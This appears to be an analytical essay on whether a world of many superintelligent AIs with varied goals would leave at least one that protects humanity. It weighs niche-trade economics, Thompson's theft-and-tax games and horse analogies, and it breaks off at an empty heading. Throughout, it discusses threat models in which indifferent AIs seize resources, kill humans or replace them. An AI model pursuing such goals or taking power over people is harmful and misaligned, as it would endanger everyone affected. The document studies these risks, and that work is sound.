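# Whether Diverse Superintelligent Goals Would Make Humanity Valuable to Some System

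## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The diversity argument is a hopeful claim about a future with many superintelligent AI systems. Its defenders accept that most of these systems might care nothing for people, but argue that if the systems' goals vary widely enough, at least one system will value humanity, and that a single such system may be enough to protect humanity.

Suppose that a hundred superintelligent systems share control of the Earth and everything within reach. Ninety-nine are indifferent systems, which give humans no weight and see a city as matter, energy and space that could serve some other purpose. The hundredth is an interested system, which would give up a little of what it has so that humans go on living. What happens to people depends on exactly what the interested system wants and whether the other ninety-nine let it have that.

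A superintelligence far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. A multipolar world has several powerful systems, none of which is in charge of the rest. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. Much of the writing on AI catastrophe assumes that one system takes over. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), calls this picture "AI monotheism" and the multipolar one "AI polytheism", which he considers still underexplored.

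### Goals, values and costs

Loosely, a goal is an outcome that a system steers towards in many different circumstances. The strict version is utility maximisation, which Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes as always doing whatever best serves a fixed scoring of outcomes, given one's beliefs. No physical system can carry out the full calculation, so real systems fall on a spectrum, with thermostats at the low end and humans closer to utility maximisation.

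A system can value a thing terminally, for its own sake, or instrumentally, as a means to something else. American farmers in 1920, for example, valued plough horses mainly instrumentally, for ploughing, and tractors later did that work faster and more cheaply. The number of horses and mules fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture.

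Yet the United States still had 6.65 million horses in 2023, according to the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* (the figure leaves out mules, so it isn't exactly comparable with the older ones). People now use horses mostly for sport, recreation and therapy, according to the Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024). The instrumental value that kept 26 million animals fed has largely gone, but some people now keep horses because they like them.

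Keeping a horse has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same resources. The horse's paddock, for example, could grow wheat. Keeping humans alive likewise takes energy, matter and space, all of which a superintelligent system could use for something else.

The niche argument, a rival hopeful argument, holds that humans would stay worth buying from even if machines did everything better, for the reason economists call comparative advantage. Bostrom is pessimistic about this in the "Of horses and men" section of his book. According to *Superintelligence 17*, wages could fall below what a human needs to live on, and people who own no capital might then depend on charity or redistribution. The diversity argument concerns where such charity could come from when the rich are machines.

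### Why an indifferent system would be dangerous

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the standard reason to doubt that a superintelligence would work out for itself that people matter. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill can serve any end. Almost any level of intelligence could therefore be combined with almost any final goal (his term for a terminal goal). Even a superintelligence whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay is possible. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. He allows some exceptions: a very dim system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and one that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the possibility that there are moral facts which would move any fully rational agent, but replies that a system could be superb at planning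 and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis covers only which minds are possible. It doesn't give the odds that developers will build any particular one, and it allows for a system interested in humanity as much as for one that counts sand.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, explains in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) why a superintelligence's indifference to people would not be harmless. Living things hold energy, and a system that burned them could pursue its goals faster. The biosphere is tiny compared with the sun and the asteroids, but Soares answers that the system does not have to choose between them. It will harvest the biosphere whenever doing so yields more energy than it uses, and it will take the sun as well. A shell of machinery around the sun would freeze the Earth even if nothing ever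 touched the people on it. Soares adds that the system would have a separate motive to kill people, because a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, and killing people may be easier than guarding against the next one.

A commenter under the post disputed that last step, saying that several AI guards for every human would use few resources compared with the human's own metabolism. That may well be right, but a system that gives people no weight would still have no reason to spend resources on the guards or the food, since it would get nothing back. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed in his reply that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Likewise, any net gain is reason enough for an indifferent system, but even a very small interest in people could outweigh a gain that small. The diversity argument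 gets most of its appeal from this possibility.

The case depends on the indifferent systems' goals. Grace points out that a system may not seek to control everything if its goal is easily satisfied or concerns only the near future. But where more resources always help, systems with different goals still conflict. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project could fail for lack of energy, the two are probably in conflict. Bostrom makes the more general claim, known as instrumental convergence, that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds the goal of increasing control over one's environment, including humans, and attributes the danger to AIs pursuing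 their goals, even without malice. A hundred systems with different goals could therefore all treat the land people live on as a resource, so variety helps only if it extends to the systems' attitudes towards people.

### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. There are many superintelligent systems.
2. Their goals vary widely.
3. At least one of them has an interest in humanity.
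4. The interest is of a kind that people's survival satisfies.
5. That system has enough power, or the others cooperate enough, for it to get its way.
6. The interest lasts.

Together, these premises imply that people survive. The first two are meant to make the third likely but do not guarantee it. The last three are easy to overlook because "someone will care about us" sounds like the whole argument.

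Horses in Maryland satisfy all six, at least for now. In a 2022 survey by the American Horse Council, 1.23 per cent of the state's households owned a horse, close to the one in a hundred of the imaginary case. Almost 70 per cent had nothing to do with horses, even as spectators, yet the state had about 94,000 horses. So a small minority can be enough, but Maryland's horse owners also rely on their neighbours to respect property law. A developer who wants a paddock has to buy it. Ninety-nine indifferent superintelligences might have no such law among themselves, or might have one that recognises no human property.

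Horses were also lucky that their keepers were human, because affection for animals is common among humans. Bostrom describes all human minds as a small and fairly tight cluster in the space of possible minds. The survival of horses shows that varied tastes within one species were enough to save another, but it is much weaker evidence about minds outside that cluster.

Csorba's figures show why the argument needs premise 4. From 1948 to 1958, the number of horses and mules slaughtered for animal food averaged about 40 per cent of the number disappearing from farms, and by 1956 most of that meat was going to dogs and cats. These animals also had buyers who valued them, but in a way that their deaths satisfied. A system might similarly value human bodies, or records of human behaviour, and have no use for living people.

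Sceptics of premise 5 usually draw on MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and expects the twenty to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. People cannot reason reliably about the code of such systems, so they cannot join agreements that rest on reading it. This is a serious objection to any plan in which humans bargain for themselves. It has less force against the diversity argument, where humans need not bargain as long as one of the superintelligences asks for them as part of the deal.

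At the upper end of Christiano's range, sparing humanity would require the systems to give up a billionth of all available resources. If the interested system holds a hundredth of the total, it could cover the whole loss with one ten-millionth of its own holdings. That looks like a small sacrifice, provided that the others are willing to trade and that no one has used up the Earth before negotiations begin.

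Some writers reach a similar conclusion without assuming that any system values humanity. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that complete extermination is far less likely with many AIs than with one, because their effects may cancel out. One AI may believe that human extinction would benefit its rivals more than itself, or may want to deal with those rivals before it attacks people. This protection depends on the rivalry, so people would lose it if the systems settled their differences and divided the planet. A system that valued humanity would still demand human survival as part of the settlement.

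Premise 6 is about time. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals as they are, since a future self with the same goals will go on promoting them. This favours the argument, but he also lists cases in which an agent might deliberately change its goals, such as discarding part of them if storing that part takes a lot of resources relative to the chance that it will ever make a difference. A faint concern for one species on one planet could be discarded for this reason. Human interest in horses has also varied over time. Across the breeds that the American Horse Council tracks, new registrations were 55 per cent lower in 2022 than in 2001.

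### Where the interested party might be

"At least one" can range over three different populations, and people who discuss the argument sometimes slide between them.

The plainest reading covers the AI systems built on Earth. These would have power where people live, which makes premise 5 easier to meet. But there may not be very many of them, and their makers may all use similar methods, in which case even a thousand AIs could all fail to value humanity.

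On a second reading, the diversity lies among the many preferences of a single system. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the idea that a superintelligence would be an optimiser with one overriding goal. Living things have many values, often inconsistent, which are triggered by different situations and keep one another in check, and the paper treats this as a source of robustness. It also notes that the texts from which language models learn express a great diversity of human goals and values. If advanced AI turns out this way, even a world with only one superintelligence could contain an interest in humanity. That interest would not require an agreement with other systems, only enough weight in the system's own decisions. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts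 that AIs may end up with slightly human-like preferences but denies that most of these would give humanity even a slightly nice future. It argues that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not therefore 95 per cent nice. Both sides agree that one system can have many preferences, but they disagree over premise 4, whether any of those preferences would be best satisfied by living, thriving people.

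The third population is civilisations elsewhere in the universe. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* observed that there could be so many of them that some would care about humans even if the average one did not. Because of the distance, a sympathetic civilisation in another galaxy can help only by influencing whoever controls the Earth, perhaps by offering to buy records of human minds.

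### What "protected" could mean

The weakest version of the argument concludes only that some humans would continue to exist. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* presents this version, since in its worst case AIs still rule the globe and treat any attempt to restore human civilisation as a threat to their goals.

A stronger version of the argument says that the people now alive would have good lives. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the long-term prospects of humanity, predicts roughly this if AIs care at least slightly about human welfare. It compares this concern to how most humans would feel about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they would not want to die out or suffer if saving it took almost no effort or resources and carried no risk. People could then live very well on resources that are meagre by the AIs' standards,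 while never again making major decisions.

In the most ambitious version of the argument, humanity gets a large share of the future. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, says this could happen only if developers knew how to make one AI in ten good. The good ones might then strike a deal that brought humanity a tenth of the universe, but the page adds that nobody is close to knowing how to make them. A system that cared only slightly about humanity would give it far less. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies that could be colonised at about four billion. A billionth of those is four galaxies, which would be enormous wealth for the eight billion people alive today but a tiny share of the total.

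Even the generous versions of the argument do not settle how people would live, as the comparison with horses shows. In the age of the car, thoroughbred breeders went from registering about 2,000 foals a year in the 1920s to more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, while the number of mules, which had little to offer except work, fell. A thoroughbred is valuable to its owner and usually well fed, but it is safe only as long as the owner can afford it and still wants it. It is not free, since other people decide whether it races, breeds or is sold. Owners' tastes also determined which kinds of horse were bred. Humans in the care of a system that valued them could be in the same position, with the system deciding how many of them there are and what they may become.

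## Whether humans would stay worth trading with for what they produce

According to the niche argument, superintelligent systems would buy what people produce, and people would live on the proceeds. They would be in the position of a plough horse in 1900, whose owner had a reason to keep it even without admiring it, because its work paid for its hay. If the argument is right, people could survive even if every system were indifferent to them.

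The argument has four steps:

1. Humans keep a comparative advantage in something, however much better machines become at everything.
2. What humans earn by trading covers their upkeep.
3. The systems gain more by trading with humans than by taking what humans have.
4. Nobody can make a better trading partner out of the same resources.

Only the claim about comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo worked out in the early nineteenth century, is close to a theorem. The other claims don't follow from it, though people who cite it as a reason for calm often treat them as if they did.

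### Comparative advantage and the cost of staying alive

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good when it gives up less of other goods to make that good than any other producer would. Even a producer that is worse at making everything can have a comparative advantage. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want thirty hot dogs and thirty buns.

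| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania is slower at both jobs but gives up fewer buns per hot dog, so it should make hot dogs. Both countries gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog. Yudkowsky uses a price of two, with Freedonia making 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania making 45 hot dogs, and the two swapping 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, Freedonia an hour sooner than without trade and Sylvania five hours sooner.

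The example so far leaves out what a Sylvanian needs to live. Suppose a meal is one hot dog in one bun, and each day she works ten hours and needs five meals. Without trade she makes six meals. With trade, at two buns per hot dog, she gets about 6.7.

Suppose that Freedonia finds a new use for the ground under her kitchen, and she has to pay a rent of two meals a day to stay there. She has 4.7 meals left if she trades and four if she doesn't. Every hour of trade still benefits both sides, but she starves even if she trades. Driving a harder bargain would not save her, because even at 2.25 buns per hot dog, the most Freedonia would pay, she would have only 4.9 meals left.

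If she owned the land and Freedonia respected her title, she could turn down the offer and eat all 6.7 meals. Her survival would depend on owning the land, because her work alone could not pay for the space it takes up.

Yudkowsky makes the same objection to the popular use of Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. The arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour will continue to exist, but the horses sent to glue factories after the car arrived show that it might not. The arithmetic also doesn't imply that people can produce more from a given amount of sunlight than a superintelligence could, and he thinks it would be odd if it did. He compares humanity to someone hoping to sell a billionaire a biscuit for $77. The billionaire must want the biscuit, value it at more than $77, and have no cheaper place to buy one.

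### How far wages could fall

Noah Smith (2026) makes the optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay he first published two years earlier. He imagines an AI that produces $1,000 of value in an hour's medical appointment, where a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. Leaving the appointment to the doctor therefore yields $2,200 in total, compared with less than $1,200 if the AI sees the patient and the doctor does something else. Smith argues that better AI doesn't weaken this case, because the more valuable the AI's best work becomes, the more value is lost by diverting the AI to anything else.

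This depends on the AI being unable to do both jobs. Smith argues that computing power is scarce and that humans don't use any, so the shortage limits only AI. He concedes that the protection disappears if anyone can turn energy into more computing power, because people need energy too. If the energy that keeps the doctor alive could run a second AI, it would go to the AI, whose work is worth $1,000, instead of the human, whose work is worth $200.

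Smith doubts that energy will be the only bottleneck. Energy prices have hardly changed, but the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law. He also expects governments to stop AI from taking the energy that people need to live, and now describes his essay as a case for some limit on data centres. A limit is sensible in an economy that humans govern, but among superintelligent systems there may be no government able to impose it. The cost of chip factories also depends on what human engineers know how to build.

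Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any human job, could push wages below subsistence, the minimum that a person needs to live. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *W* is land, *A* is the level of technology, and the three exponents add up to one. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. An AI that can replace a worker counts as labour, so building more AIs increases *L*. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *n* while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of *n*⁻ᶜ, where *c* is the exponent on land. If *c* is 0.1 and labour and capital both grow a millionfold, the wage falls to about a quarter of what it was,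 and technology would have to improve about fourfold to restore it.

Barnett thinks that improving technology may outweigh the effect of scarce land and energy on wages for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of only 1 per cent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, scarce land and energy would push wages down.

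In an economy of humans alone, wages that fall below subsistence recover, because workers die and labour becomes scarcer. AIs that need less energy than people would prevent that recovery, because they could keep multiplying at wages too low to feed a human. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

His guesses are only about wages. He is broadly optimistic about how people will live, because they could draw on investments, government welfare and charity. But investments protect people only while someone enforces their property rights, and welfare and charity depend on someone being willing to give.

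Superintelligent competitors could also price people out of the tools that make their work productive. Suppose a person can bring in ten tonnes of grain a day with a harvester, but only a tenth of a tonne by hand. A superintelligent system can bring in twenty tonnes with the same harvester, so it can pay the owner up to twenty tonnes a day in rent, which no human driver can match. More harvesters will not help as long as the system can bring in twenty tonnes a day with each one. The driver is left with what she can gather by hand, even though the total harvest has grown. Anyone who already owned a harvester is better off, since she can rent it out for more than she earned by driving it.

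In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more hopeful result about wages. The paper assumes that computers can do any kind of work with some fixed amount of computing power. Nobody will then pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. But Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, because some workers could always withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to. An efficient economy would not keep them out of that zone unless they contributed at least as much outside it.

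Restrepo points out that the proof fails if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. The harvester example fails because workers who withdraw from the AI economy still need harvesters and fields. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy and partly because people own those resources. Like Barnett, he assumes that human property survives.

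Restrepo also explains why AI would do every kind of essential work, rather than leave some kinds to humans as a simple reading of Ricardo might suggest. If Freedonia had a million times as many workers, it would want far more hot dogs than Sylvania could ever make. It would have to make its own, and Sylvania's contribution would be negligible. Similarly, an economy with fast-growing computing power has to automate all the work that growth depends on. People might keep jobs in hospitality or live performance, but only because their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

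Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and up to 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that could exist in the long run. On these figures, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power, and labour's share of income could be no larger than that. People could be richer than they are today even though their work would add almost nothing to the economy.

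Some economists think that this underrates human workers. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, accepts that higher wages are not guaranteed but argues that AI will not displace people as machines displaced horses. Humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so the two can specialise and trade, and humans can also use new technology and will control the wealth that AI creates. Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, notes that most studies find firms slow to replace workers with equipment when wages rise. Those studies describe an economy in which machines still need people to run them, so they are weak evidence about one in which machines don't. Tabarrok's point about wealth matters more, but it depends on people owning the AIs, and the diversity argument is about AIs that own themselves.

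### When a stronger party would trade instead of taking

The argument from trade assumes that an AI would pay for human labour rather than take what it wants. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people if they already have guarantees that protect them, but that trade adds no security of its own. Trade between countries is a poor guide, because much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader has to spend time and effort rebuilding. Yudkowsky gives the European settlement of the Americas as a case where the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more to the stronger side, the Europeans, than their land.

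In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) works out when a superintelligence would not benefit from taking what humans own. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that is indifferent to humans and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson analyses four games, in which humans have less and less power to resist.

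In the opening game, a human government can still punish theft, such as by cutting off the system's electricity or computing power. The system would most like to steal unpunished, but it would rather trade than be punished. Even when humans can punish a theft, they will do so only if they would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If they would lose 10 by tolerating a theft and 4 by punishing it, the threat is credible and the system trades. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, the system knows they won't, and it steals.

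Next, Thompson makes the system too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals. Humans can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The local system can take everything and drive them away, or it can "skim", taking less so that they stay. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything, *T* what it gets in each period by skimming, and *s* what it can still take in each later period once people have left. Its patience is *δ*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value it places on zinc in the next period relative to zinc now. Skimming pays at least as well as stealing if:

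*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*)

This simplifies to *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*. For example, if *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the system skims as long as *δ* is at least 0.5. It gives up 4 units of zinc today to avoid losing 4 units in every later period.

Thompson calls this a "market for theft". Humans never get a fair price because the system always does better by skimming than by trading. Their threat to leave works only if a rival would take less from them than the local system steals. Thompson suggests several reasons a rival might take less, such as having less use for zinc or being more benevolent. If the reason is benevolence, the humans are relying on the same variety of attitudes predicted by the diversity argument.

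In the third game, people can no longer leave, perhaps because the systems collude or one of them is much stronger than the rest. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity. The system chooses between stealing everything and levying a tax that leaves people with a reason to keep producing. The condition is the same as before, with *T* as the tax and *s* as the small amount people would produce after losing everything.

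Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition, because a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. It might even commit itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would dare to produce more. He accepts that such a system could amount to a slave owner, but argues that it would still provide food, healthcare and education when these raised output, and would have no reason to be gratuitously cruel. However, the same reasoning gives the system no reason to feed people who will never produce anything it wants.

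In the final game the system has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many systems have a weak claim on the same people. Humans move first, and they produce only enough for themselves because the system would steal any surplus. The system can then steal the little there is, leave them alone, or pay in advance for zinc that they will make later. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's research on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. If bought zinc is worth *E* to the system and leaving people alone is worth *I*, the system pays in advance when it values zinc at the end of the delay at least *I*/*E* times as much as zinc now. With *E* at 6 and *I* at 3, it has to value the later zinc at least half as much. A less patient system leaves the humans alone, and they live at subsistence.

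Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere to go, and the system is short-sighted. A powerful and indifferent system would therefore not necessarily ruin everyone in its reach. Plunder destroys future income, so a system that wants that income has a selfish reason for restraint.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the income is worth having. Thompson defends this in a footnote with comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence could make zinc better than people can but has more valuable uses for its computing power. Smith makes the same argument about the doctor, and both fail if the resources that support people could support more computing power. The threat to stop producing can influence a buyer who needs the zinc, but if Restrepo is right about labour's share, a strike by all of humanity would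 barely affect the economy.

### Building a better partner

The systems in Thompson's games can trade with people, steal or skim from them, tax them or ignore them, but they cannot replace them with a better producer. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares thinks that a sufficiently capable AI would replace them. He argues that humans keep cows largely because nobody can yet rearrange a cow's material into something more useful. Laboratories are trying to grow meat without cows, and the number of cows may collapse if they succeed. Similarly, he thinks an AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms "into an even better trading partner", and he doubts that humans are the best partners their atoms could make.

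Adding this option to Thompson's third game changes the result. Keep the same numbers, so that the system can steal 10 units at once or tax people 6 units in every period. Now let it seize the 10 units, spend 20 on machines and collect 7 units from the machines in each later period. Replacing people beats taxing them if:

10 − 20 + 7*δ*/(1 − *δ*) > 6/(1 − *δ*)

A system with a *δ* between 0.5 and about 0.94 taxes people and lets them live, but a more patient one replaces them. In Thompson's version, more patience always makes people safer, but once replacement is possible, the most patient systems are the most dangerous. Thompson also gives good reasons to expect a superintelligence to be patient. Cheaper machines increase the danger. If they cost 5 units instead of 20, replacement is worthwhile at any *δ* above 0.5, so no range of patience keeps people safe.

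Competition between systems would not help humans much either. They could flee to a rival, but a rival with access to the same machines would have no more use for humans than the first system did. The power to punish is the only protection in Thompson's model that would still work, and humans probably could not punish a superintelligence.

This assumes that the machines yield more than the tax. If they brought in 5 units instead of 7, the system would never replace anyone, however patient it was. The dispute between Thompson and Soares is therefore largely about the engineering question of whether something else could produce more than humans do from the same matter, energy and space.

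Humans may not stay worth trading with for what they produce. A commenter under *What about the horses* observed that the 100 watts or so needed to support a human worker could instead run a new AI that did the job much better. Another commenter, under *Four futures for cognitive labor*, expected that AI companies would eventually want people's land but not their labour, and compared this to the enclosures in England, when landowners fenced off fields that villagers had used. A landlord who found sheep more profitable than tenants had no need to trade with the tenants, even though the tenants could still work.

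However, people already exist, maintain themselves and raise their own replacements. A new superintelligence with few factories might need fewer resources to trade for human labor than to build machines that do the same work. The argument that humans would stay worth trading with is most plausible in this early period, which could last years or weeks depending on how quickly the systems can expand their own industry.

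In AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants*, Grace argues that people would gain a good deal from trading with ants if the two could communicate. Both sides would benefit even from an agreement that the ants move elsewhere and humans don't kill them. Humans and AIs can already talk to each other, so that obstacle wouldn't arise. But ants can do many things that humans cannot, and at some point humans may have no abilities that an AI lacks. Grace wonders whether an AI would want to keep trading with ants for longer than with people.

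Thompson suggests that humans could instead bribe a self-sufficient system to stop harming them as a side effect of its projects. The greater the harm, the more they would be willing to offer. But if the system needs nothing humans make, a bribe would work only if it wants something else they own. If it wants their land, it could take that without offering anything in return.

### Goods that only a human can make

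If people attend a concert because the musicians are human, machines cannot replace those musicians. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Philip Trammell shows that even a mild taste for such "human-intrinsic" goods could, in principle, give workers most of the income in a fully automated economy.

Suppose that a person's wellbeing depends on the quantity *K* of things made by machines and the quantity *L* of things made by humans, according to this formula:

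10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

In this example, a person can gain up to ten units of wellbeing from machine-made goods but at most one from human-made goods, such as concerts. Each extra machine-made good adds less wellbeing than the one before, so people will pay less for it. If the supply of human-made goods stays at 1, humans receive about 9 per cent of all spending when the supply of machine-made goods is also 1, 52 per cent when it is 5, and 99 per cent when it is 10.

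Trammell doesn't expect this to happen. Natural beaches and historical artefacts will also stay scarce, and people may spend their money on those instead of on human work. Audiences also have limited time, and going to a human concert means missing entertainment that may be better in every way except that humans don't perform it. Most importantly, people keep inventing new things to want.

As people grew richer, they bought new goods such as cars and smartphones, though an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that they would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on songs. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales similarly fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today, as companies developed other drinks. Trammell allows that demand for some human performances may last, since people spend more on watching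 humans play chess than on watching programs play it, and he finds it hard to imagine people preferring to watch machines play football. On balance he thinks the taste for human work will slow the fall in labour's share of income but not reverse it.

A small share need not mean poverty, because a tiny part of an enormous economy could feed everyone. But people would still need a source of income. In Trammell's examples the audience is human, and its money comes from wages or from the machines it owns. If humans owned no machines and only humans cared for their performances, a singer and a footballer could sell each other tickets, but both would have to buy food and electricity from the systems. Those purchases would take money out of the human economy, and no outside income would replace it.

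A superintelligent system that wanted to hear humans sing could pay them to do it. An indifferent system would accept an identical performance from a machine and save on the singer's upkeep, so only an interested system would pay extra for a human singer. The niche in human-made goods therefore depends on premise 3 of the diversity argument, that at least one interested system exists.

Such a customer would put the singer in a much stronger position than the zinc producer. Her price would depend on how much the system likes human singing, and a cheaper machine could not undercut her. But a taste for human performance might support very few people. A hundred orchestras employ about eight thousand musicians, and a system that likes football may want only the best players. A system that likes singing might also be content with recordings, or lose interest in singers who are past their best.

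In the table below, demand for goods because humans made them counts towards the diversity argument.

| | Niche argument | Diversity argument |
|---|---|---|
| What is valued | What humans produce | Humans themselves, or something only humans can do |
| Who must value it | Any buyer, even an indifferent system | At least one interested system |
| What could replace it | Any producer that does the same work with less upkeep | Nothing, if the system wants living people; otherwise records, copies or a few specimens |
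| When it fails | Earnings fall below upkeep, taking pays better than trading, or a better producer becomes available | No system is interested, the interest does not require people to live, or the interested system cannot get its way or stops caring |

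## What kind of interest in humanity would keep people alive and well

Premise 4 of the diversity argument requires an interest that people's survival satisfies, unlike the pet-food makers' interest in horses, which is satisfied by slaughtering them. Three questions help identify the interests that would protect people. Would records, copies or simulations satisfy the interest as well as living humans do? Would some other arrangement of the same matter satisfy it better than living humans do? Would edited people satisfy it better than people as they are?

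The answers differ for six interests that a system might take in people:

| Interest | Would records or simulations do? | Would the same matter do better in another form? | Does it favour people as they are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Mostly yes | Yes, once people hold few surprises | No |
| Scientific study | Mostly yes | Yes, if other evidence is cheaper | Only while the study lasts |
| History and preservation | Yes | Yes, as an archive | Yes, even if they want to change |
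| Affection | Not if it is for particular people | Yes, if it is for a type | Often not |
| Respect for what weak agents want | Only if people agree to it | No | Yes, unless they choose to change |
| A duty not to kill | No | No | It leaves this open |

Only respect for what weak agents want passes all three tests, and only if the system interprets those wants sensibly. A duty not to kill would protect people's lives but do little to ensure that they live well. The other interests look safer than they are because we easily picture them in a human who also has the usual human values.

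### Curiosity

Elon Musk is the best-known person to argue in public that AI would spare humans because they are interesting. In July 2023, while explaining the plans of his new company xAI, he said that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together.

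Musk gave a fuller version in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. Wiping people out, he said, would free only enough material to add a tiny number of identical robots relative to the total, and the AI would lose the information that humanity holds. Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that an AI would value variety as well as numbers. He called these outcomes probabilities, not certainties, and he doesn't expect humans to control something far more intelligent than they are.

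A system that values variety could have some reason to keep humans even if it can design minds that interest it more. Suppose a curious system gives a planet of humans a score of 100 and a planet of some newly designed kind of mind a score of 500. A second planet of the same new minds scores only 1, because the system would learn little from a repeat. It can put the new minds on Mars, and it then gains more from keeping humans on Earth than from filling Earth with the same minds. But if it can design another kind of mind that scores 400, and then one that scores 300, each of these would be a better use of the Earth than humans are. Humans keep the Earth only if the system runs out of new designs that score above 100 before it runs out of other planets to put them on. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence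 could design minds that are far more diverse than humans and need far fewer resources to run.

A bigger problem for Musk's argument is that a curious system could study records of people instead of keeping them alive. Scott Alexander replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies is rarely good for the flies. A curious system might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then study simulated humans, perhaps as crude as the citizens in the game SimCity. Alexander himself predicts that it would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and eventually lose interest in the simulations too. He adds that what counts as interesting depends on the definition. By some mathematical measures, random noise is more complex than a person, so a system that used such a measure might prefer noise.

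Curiosity for its own sake doesn't help much either, because it might not require living humans. *Maximal curiousity is not useful* contrasts a child who loves dinosaurs with people who want truths because they help with predictions. The child's interest may well last longer, since it doesn't depend on any practical use, but children can love dinosaurs with only bones, pictures and plastic models.

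The neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar claim before Musk did. The headline of his 2017 interview with The Hindu was *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. But on the Lex Fridman Podcast he predicted that life and the history of civilisation would fascinate AIs only until they understood them, and that AIs would then learn most from other AIs. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consultancy BCG, he compared people to ants. Humans take little interest in ants but don't set out to kill them, and all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans. This comparison assumes that indifference is harmless. Humans can ignore most ants because they have no good use for the matter ants are made of, but a superintelligence might have a use for ours.

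### Humans as evidence and as heritage

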